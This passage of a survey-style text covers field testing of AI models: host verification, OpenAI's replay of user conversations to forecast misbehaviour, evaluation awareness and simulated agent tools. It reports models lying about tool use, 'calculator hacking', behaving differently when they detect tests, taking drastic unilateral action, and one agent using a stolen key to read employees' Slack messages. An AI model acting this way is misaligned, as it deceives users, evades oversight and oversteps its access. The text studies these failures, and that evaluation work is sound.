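| 30 | 3,100 | 94,000 |

A popular app runs on more than enough phones for the first row, but a researcher with 25 workstations has too few machines for any row and has to imitate different environments by changing the settings.

The 0.1% ceiling applies to faults that depend on a fixed condition, such as the phone's model. Other conditions change over time on a single machine. For example, a cache eventually fills up, so Invite could find the full-cache fault on one computer.

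The calculation also assumes the tester samples environments at random, which is hard to do with volunteers. People who volunteer to test ACE+TAO are probably programmers with programmers' machines. If a fault occurs only on old phones whose owners never volunteer, recruiting more volunteers will not reveal it.

The oracle has to be reliable too. If it misses half the failures, the tester needs twice as many environments. False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. In the 3,000-environment example, the tester should expect about three real failures. An oracle that wrongly fails one working program in 100 would add about 30 false ones, so someone would have to investigate about 33 reports to find the three real failures.

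Finally, the reports must be honest and accurate. If a client crashes halfway through a test but reports a pass, the sample is smaller than it looks. Skoll's volunteers had little reason to cheat, but honesty is a bigger concern when the machines belong to a company selling access to them.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The same model can behave differently from one server to another, and a chatbot's user cannot choose the chip that runs it and normally does not know which chip that is. Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own service and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs them on chips designed by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

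In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, none of them in the models' weights:

- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change in how the system distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
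- **Stray words.** From August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
- **A compiler bug.** Also from August 25, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden bug in the software that translates programs for Google's chips. The model could then lose its most probable next word. The bug came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

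The first fault could give one user a run of bad answers while another noticed nothing, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says these evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a faulty line of code may notice and correct it, so the final program still passes and the benchmark score is the same, even though the user has waited longer and paid more.

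Averages can also hide a fault like the first one. Suppose, for illustration, that the right servers answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the wrong ones 80%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls from 90% to 89.92%. Detecting that difference would take about 2.2 million answers with the fault and as many without it, by the formula used earlier for the newsletter test. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about 5,900 of each would be enough. If the tester knew which kind of server produced each answer, 200 from each kind would be enough. This is a good reason to record the environment with every result, as Skoll does.

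Users had already complained about the problem, but the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault.

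Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This is online field testing with the laboratory's own prompts, so it covers the real chips, compilers and routing without anyone having to read users' conversations. Anthropic also planned better tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. Even in early August, when the wrong servers received 0.8% of the traffic, a few hundred separate requests would very probably have reached at least one of those servers, but recognising a worse answer would have been harder.

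### Comparing hosts with a reference

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can host the model on servers the developer doesn't control. A host may quantize the weights (store them less precisely) to save money, or make a mistake in setting up the model, and its customers see only the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. Benchmark accuracy checks can miss a change because they often use only the model's most likely next word at each step, whereas users often get answers sampled at random.

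Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a colour. The reference answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the host answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. The most likely answer is the same for both, so a test of the most likely answer finds no difference. Gao and colleagues instead measure how often pairs of answers agree:

distance = (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the host) − 2 × (agreement between the two)

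Two answers from the reference agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the host with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the host matched the reference. For longer answers, the researchers count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). To check whether chance could explain a measured distance, a tester can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large.

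In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test's median chance of detecting a changed model was 77.4%. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which makes a model's text recognisable later. The test was much less likely to detect a smaller reduction in precision.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 combinations of hosts and Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in their simulations, one or two would have failed by chance even if every host had run Meta's weights unchanged. A host can also fail without giving worse answers, since even a harmless watermark changes the distribution of outputs. But some hosts' versions were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

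Later methods use more information from the reference model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single answer from the host, generates about 100 from the reference model, and checks how the host's words rank among the reference model's probabilities. The tester needs a copy of the model but does not need the host's cooperation.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, built a more practical test after users complained that some hosts' versions were bad at using tools. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures what share of the host's tool calls have the correct format, and how closely the host's model matches Moonshot's service in when it calls a tool. The measure of matching is an F1 score, which combines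 the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made.

The model's output is partly random, so even Moonshot's own service scored only about 76% on the first measure in the company's repeated tests of Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 73%. In November 2025, two of the listed hosts fell below that, at 72.2% and 68.1%. For another version, K2 0905, the threshold was 80%. The host Nebius scored 50.6% and Groq scored 69.5%. Groq's tool calls were all correctly formatted, so checking format alone would have missed its low score. Another host, Together, met the threshold, but 28% of its calls were malformed, which the first measure alone would have missed.

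A host can fail this test even with an exact copy of the weights. Moonshot's service corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and the company advises hosts to add software that forces the output into the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a programmer used the verifier to find out why Kimi K2 performed poorly on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Part of the fix was a newer chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

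*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot had found that many of the odd benchmark results users reported came from wrong settings for random sampling, so the new verifier first checks that the host enforces the right ones. It then tests the hosted model on reading text in images, visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems need very long answers, which expose memory-handling errors and quantization losses that don't show up in short answers. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also planned a public ranking of hosts, and it gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find mistakes before users do.

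Moonshot has a commercial interest in how its service compares with its competitors'. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) does similar tests using a reference copy that it runs itself. On its test of tool use, some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits got at most half the reference's score on difficult science questions.

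Hosts do not always differ this much. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis found that 11 services offering Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 101% of the reference. The lowest score came from Databricks, which also offered a much shorter context window than the others, so it could take in less text at once. These results can quickly become outdated because a host may change its software the next day. Artificial Analysis's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes them as dated snapshots, not live monitoring.

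### The same model in different agent products

An agent's performance also depends on the product around the model. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of six models and four agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their business. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, while the same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex.

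These models are no longer current, and the comparison may exaggerate the effect on users, because people who choose Codex often use OpenAI's models with it. The result still shows that testing the model alone can be a poor way to judge the product. Of the 27 AI companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product.

AlphaEval takes its tasks from real businesses, but it is not a field test, because the agents work on copies of the companies' documents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where mistakes do no damage. AlphaEval also has no reference to compare the agents against. When a host's version of Kimi differs from Moonshot's, the host has probably made a mistake or saved money, but Claude Code and Codex are different products, so neither can be the reference for the other. Lu and colleagues therefore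 had to judge the work itself, using criteria they developed with experts at the companies.

### What fixed prompts leave out

Skoll's method transfers to AI servers more easily than Invite's transfers to agents. Skoll ran on computers that people had to lend, whereas anyone with an account can send prompts to a host. The prompts contain nobody's private data, and a bad answer harms no one because no one relies on it. The reference serves as an oracle even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. The tester pays for the answers and so bears most of the cost.

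But comparing a host's copy of a model with a reference copy shows only where they differ. If the model mixes up two emails on its developer's own servers, a host that reproduces the mistake still passes. A verifier can therefore show that earlier safety tests apply to another host's copy, provided that its prompts cover the relevant behaviour, but it cannot fill gaps in those tests.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This would detect changes like the ones at Anthropic, but it would also flag every deliberate improvement.

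Hosts could also learn to recognise the test. Moonshot has published half of its 4,000 prompts so that hosts can check their own work, and a dishonest host could send those prompts to a better server. None of these sources reports a host doing this. Moonshot keeps the other half private, which offers some protection. The method of Gao and colleagues also offers some, because it works with prompts that customers choose.

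Some conditions on a server are also hard to reproduce with a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic's compiler bug depended partly on what the chip was doing before and after the faulty step. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so running each prompt once on each type of chip would have proved little.

Moonshot's test can also miss rare failures. A fault that affects one request in a thousand would probably occur about four times in the test's 4,000 requests. Four odd replies would hardly change the average, and Moonshot allows hosts to score three or four points below its own service. More requests would help only with faults that the test's prompts can trigger. Many of the conditions that matter to a chatbot's users arise in their own conversations, which can be long, untidy and full of earlier mistakes. OpenAI has tried to cover these conditions by replaying recorded conversations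 with new models.

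## Replaying users' conversations with a new model: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to learn how an unreleased model would have answered people who used the previous one. They take a real ChatGPT conversation, remove the old model's reply to one of the user's messages, and have the new model write its own. This is ex vivo testing, because the conversation comes from the field but the user never sees the new reply.

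Researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. Developers usually test models on prompts they have invented, or picked because earlier models handled them badly. Such prompts can show whether a model is capable of a certain failure, but not how often users will encounter it. A model may also recognise an invented prompt as a test and behave better than usual.

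### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes a conversation prefix, and discard the rest.
2. **Generate new replies.** The candidate model continues each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
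3. **Look for new misbehaviour.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the forecasts.** For each kind of misbehaviour, a grader model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. **Check after release.** The same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

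Suppose a user asks for a train route, gets an answer, and then asks ChatGPT to look up the fare. If the researchers choose the second message, the new model receives both messages and the old model's answer to the first. It then has to look up the fare or say that it can't.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They also excluded conversations with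 attached files, which their software could not process, so the forecasts don't cover questions about uploaded documents, such as a lease.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task.

The oracle was GPT-5 Thinking, which graded both the simulated and the real replies. An accurate forecast therefore shows only that the method can predict what this grader will flag. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools both before and after release, the forecast could still match the measured rate exactly. OpenAI had validated the graders in earlier work, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

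### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test of the method, since those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers filed a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved their software and filed a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

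| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where lies about tools tripled and the forecast was almost exactly right. The largest error is in the last row, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser tool to do a sum but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was for a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

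Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The forecast for a misbehaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or about 7.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict the direction of change in how common a misbehaviour was. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in 84% of cases. For some kinds of disallowed content, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Here the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

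Those percentages are 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not show any change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the Challenging Prompts got seven. Using a test that every model passes is a real weakness, but in the other categories the simulation was ahead by only two correct answers.

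### Assuming that nothing will change

The simulation did less well against a much cheaper method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies and K the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the study does not support the claim that simulation forecasts better.

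The fabricated-facts category had a large influence on this result. These errors were common and the simulation forecast less than half their real rate, so this miss hurt its average more than any other. Without it, the average would have favoured the simulation. The researchers first entered the old model's rate for this category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better, and corrected the mistake after seeing the outcomes.

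Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. Its forecasts had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has only the forecasts and doesn't know which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight categories. A forecast of a large change was therefore a reason to investigate, but hardly enough to decide whether to release the model.

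The simulation's forecasts were also closer than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. This is weak evidence too. The researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts they filed before the release gave a p-value of 0.13.

### Two sources of error

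A replay differs from real use in two ways. The software that runs the model may not match ChatGPT's, and people may talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use, then

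r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right shows the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the test software are the same in both replays. The second shows the effect of the software, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same.

Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 15, and a replay of GPT-5.2's gives 20. The software has halved the rate, and using older conversations has raised it by a third. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

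The largest errors came mainly from the software. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their system for generating replies and the one that served users.

This is encouraging, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. OpenAI seems to have made progress by the time of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests for that model. When it replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.5 using the same model, the median error was a factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it also compared one simulation with another, so that a fault affecting both equally would cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of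 replies.

However, after OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5, the improvements changed its test software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with what happened. OpenAI therefore did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5, the step that distinguishes this method from an ordinary safety test. It says it will give priority to making such checks possible in future.

The effect of changed conversations may not stay small either. All the models in the study belonged to one series and did broadly similar things. If a new model could book flights, people would start asking it to change their bookings, and the old conversations would contain no such requests. Even for a single model, rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the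 system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

### A user who cannot react

The simulation ends after one reply from the new model. If that reply gives the wrong train fare, a real user might object, and the model might then apologise, insist that it is right or invent a source. The replay cannot show which it would do, because the user's next message responded to the old model and the researchers removed it.

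OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That is plausible for harassment or a lie about a tool, which the grader can recognise in a single reply, but less reassuring for misbehaviour that builds up gradually. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, about three times the forecast of 10.6. Simulating only one reply could explain the difference, but so could other faults in the simulation.

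A related problem is that the new model enters a conversation shaped by its predecessor's replies. If those replies were careful and polite, the new model may continue in the same way. After release, its own habits will accumulate over the conversation. The comparison between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations, which is possible only after release, captures some of this effect because users had by then been reacting to GPT-5.4 for weeks.

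### New and rare failures

The third step, the search for unlisted misbehaviour, has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before the release. The researchers established this after they already knew about the problem. It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misalignment they measured in any of the models.

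For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none that did. The threshold follows from the sample size, because a misbehaviour at that rate would be expected to occur 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, and one retrospective success is weak support for that assumption.

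A simulation is likely to miss rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, by the formula used earlier for rare faults on users' machines). A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says that in the experiments so far, the method could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

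Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a filter could pick out 1% of conversations that contained nearly all the cases of a certain failure. The failure would then occur once in 100,000 of the selected conversations, so a simulation of 1 million of them would contain about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate among all conversations. This works only if the developer knows roughly which conversations are likely to contain the failure, and it cannot find a failure in a kind of conversation that users have not yet had. The researchers recommend keeping the older tests for such dangers.

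### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which matters because a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. To measure it, the researchers showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copy labelled 5.1% of the simulated deployment conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of those from each group of traditional tests.

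The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Spotting a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted. The researchers therefore had a monitor search GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This measure misses any suspicion the model does not write down.

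The comparison with traditional tests makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Several of those tests were sets of programming or mathematics problems that their authors had no reason to disguise. OpenAI also says that many of its own safety tests already use real conversations and do not have this problem. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but before a release the candidate model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that model's style.

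Other researchers have tried to make invented tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) modified Petri, a program in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools while the model being tested responds. In their version, the auditor writes four drafts of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises each one twice, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use.

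Ahlqvist and colleagues then showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation at a time and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The new method raised the rate at which the model chose the audit from 10% to 26% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 2% to 7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In programming tests, running the tested model inside a real agent product such as Claude Code also made audits seem more realistic to Sonnet 4.6 but made little difference to Opus 4.8.

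The more realistic audits tended to stray from what they were supposed to test. For example, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic action on its own, such as emailing a regulator, when it was given proof of wrongdoing, an order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The revisions made these situations more ordinary, and the model took drastic action less often. Extreme situations look like tests partly because they are rare in real life. Replayed conversations avoid this problem because they include few extreme situations, so they cannot replace tests of how a model behaves in an emergency.

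### When the new model can act

Agents are harder to replay than chats because the replay also needs the files and services they used. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. An unreleased model with access to the live versions could also leak data or damage a system, which is the kind of harm the forecast is meant to prevent.

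Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool might have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original run**, so that it could give the same answer to the same command and reproduce temporary faults such as a failed connection.
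- **A copy of the code** as it was at the time, in which it could execute commands that did not need the network.
- **A database of past tool calls** and the responses to them.
- **Read-only access** to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, one real run and one simulated run from the same starting point, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

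This shows that the simulated runs look real to GPT-5.4, but not that the simulator is right about what an action would have caused. Suppose the agent deletes old files from a shared folder and the simulator replies, as a real tool might, that 214 files were removed. If a colleague's project needed one of those files, nothing in the transcript would show it, so the discriminator could not detect the problem. Read-only access does not help, because it cannot reveal the effects of a change.

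The 49.5% is also an average over mostly routine tasks. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. This is likely when the new model does something its predecessor would not have done, so the simulator may have the least information in the cases that matter most.

More encouragingly, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had with the real ones. Simulated tools can apparently provoke the same behaviour as real ones. That is enough to forecast how often an agent will try to do something it should not, but not to establish the consequences.

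OpenAI has used the method in this way for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each repeated 54,218 internal Codex tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, which would have given an unreleased model access to employees' messages if the tools had been live.

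Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, more than the earlier results would suggest. The rate was 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may exist because Astra mentions tests more often in any setting. OpenAI considers it more informative that a discriminator based on Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the discriminator only read finished runs, while the 9.6% figure measures suspicion in the model under test, and that suspicion could change the result. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so open suspicion does not seem to explain the difference.

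Some failures may appear only when an agent works for much longer than one turn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. The company's own working environment provided the conditions that the earlier tests lacked, but using the model there exposed its staff and systems to the risk.

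### Public conversations for outside auditors

Independent researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. This is useful for data so old, but the error is large enough to hide most of the changes from one model to the next.

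Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depends on the behaviour. In a related study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

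Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models also tested in Petri audits, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. They are unsure whether this means that ordinary chats reveal something about more serious misbehaviour, or that both methods mostly measure general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

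Sheahan and Carroll could calculate WildChat's errors only because they could compare it with OpenAI's private data, which an outside auditor would not have. The errors may be larger for another company's models, since the WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, and only that company could measure them.

WildChat is weakest for the kinds of AI use that have changed most. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. A better public collection would need long, recent conversations in which models use tools, but these often contain people's private documents, messages and plans.

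## Private data as test conditions: donated chat histories and tests kept on the device

Researchers who developed field testing for ordinary software paid little attention to this kind of private data. Bertolino and colleagues found that only one of the eight studies that address privacy or security has either as a main topic. They warn that a failure report can accidentally reveal a user's data, and that an attacker could misuse the testing software.

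Murphy and colleagues considered what Invite should do after a failed test. It could send the vendor a snapshot of the program's memory and the machine's files, which would help engineers reproduce the fault. The researchers acknowledged that this might raise privacy and security issues, and left the question open.

Engineers could reproduce the full-cache fault in OSCache without the user's data because the fault did not depend on what the cache contained. A chatbot's reply, however, can depend on any sentence in its context, so removing the private parts may also remove the cause of the failure.

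### How two weeks of chat history changed models' advice

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much a real chat history changes a model's behaviour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. The researchers asked students at US colleges to spend two weeks using the study's chatbot for anything they would normally ask an AI model. The chatbot ran GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each person's questions in one long conversation. The 38 students in the final sample asked an average of 90 questions each. They could delete anything they wanted to keep out of the study, but only six did.

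The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. In all ten cases, the forum had blamed the person asking. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample.

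Each model answered with no history, with a student's real history, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the history. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
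| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

In a fourth condition, the researchers used synthetic histories of the same length, made up of unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, irrelevant text had about the same effect as two weeks of a real person's questions, so a tester interested only in that effect would not have needed the students' conversations.

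The memory profiles had much larger effects on three of the models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the students' details. An invented profile with the same instruction would have helped settle the question, but they did not include one.

Private details mattered more clearly in a second experiment, on politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained US policies with and without a student's history, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately from the history, the rating was a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. The students were also the oracle, since nobody else could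 say whether an explanation reflected their views.

With only 38 students in the sample, there was a 46% chance that a problem affecting one user in 50 would affect none of them (0.98³⁸). The regression behind the table has separate terms for men and for liberals, so its main figures, as written, describe only the eight students who were neither. The adjustments for the other groups were not statistically significant. Llama produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, and the researchers excluded those cases. The models are out of date, and the newest of them, GPT-5.1, showed no significant change.

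Memory can affect safety as well as flattery. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that, for most kinds of harmful request, assistants with harmless memories of a user complied more often than assistants without memory. The effect was largest in systems that stored detailed memories and smaller in those that stored abstract ones. A test of the model without its memory system could miss this effect.

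### Histories from people whom chatbots had harmed

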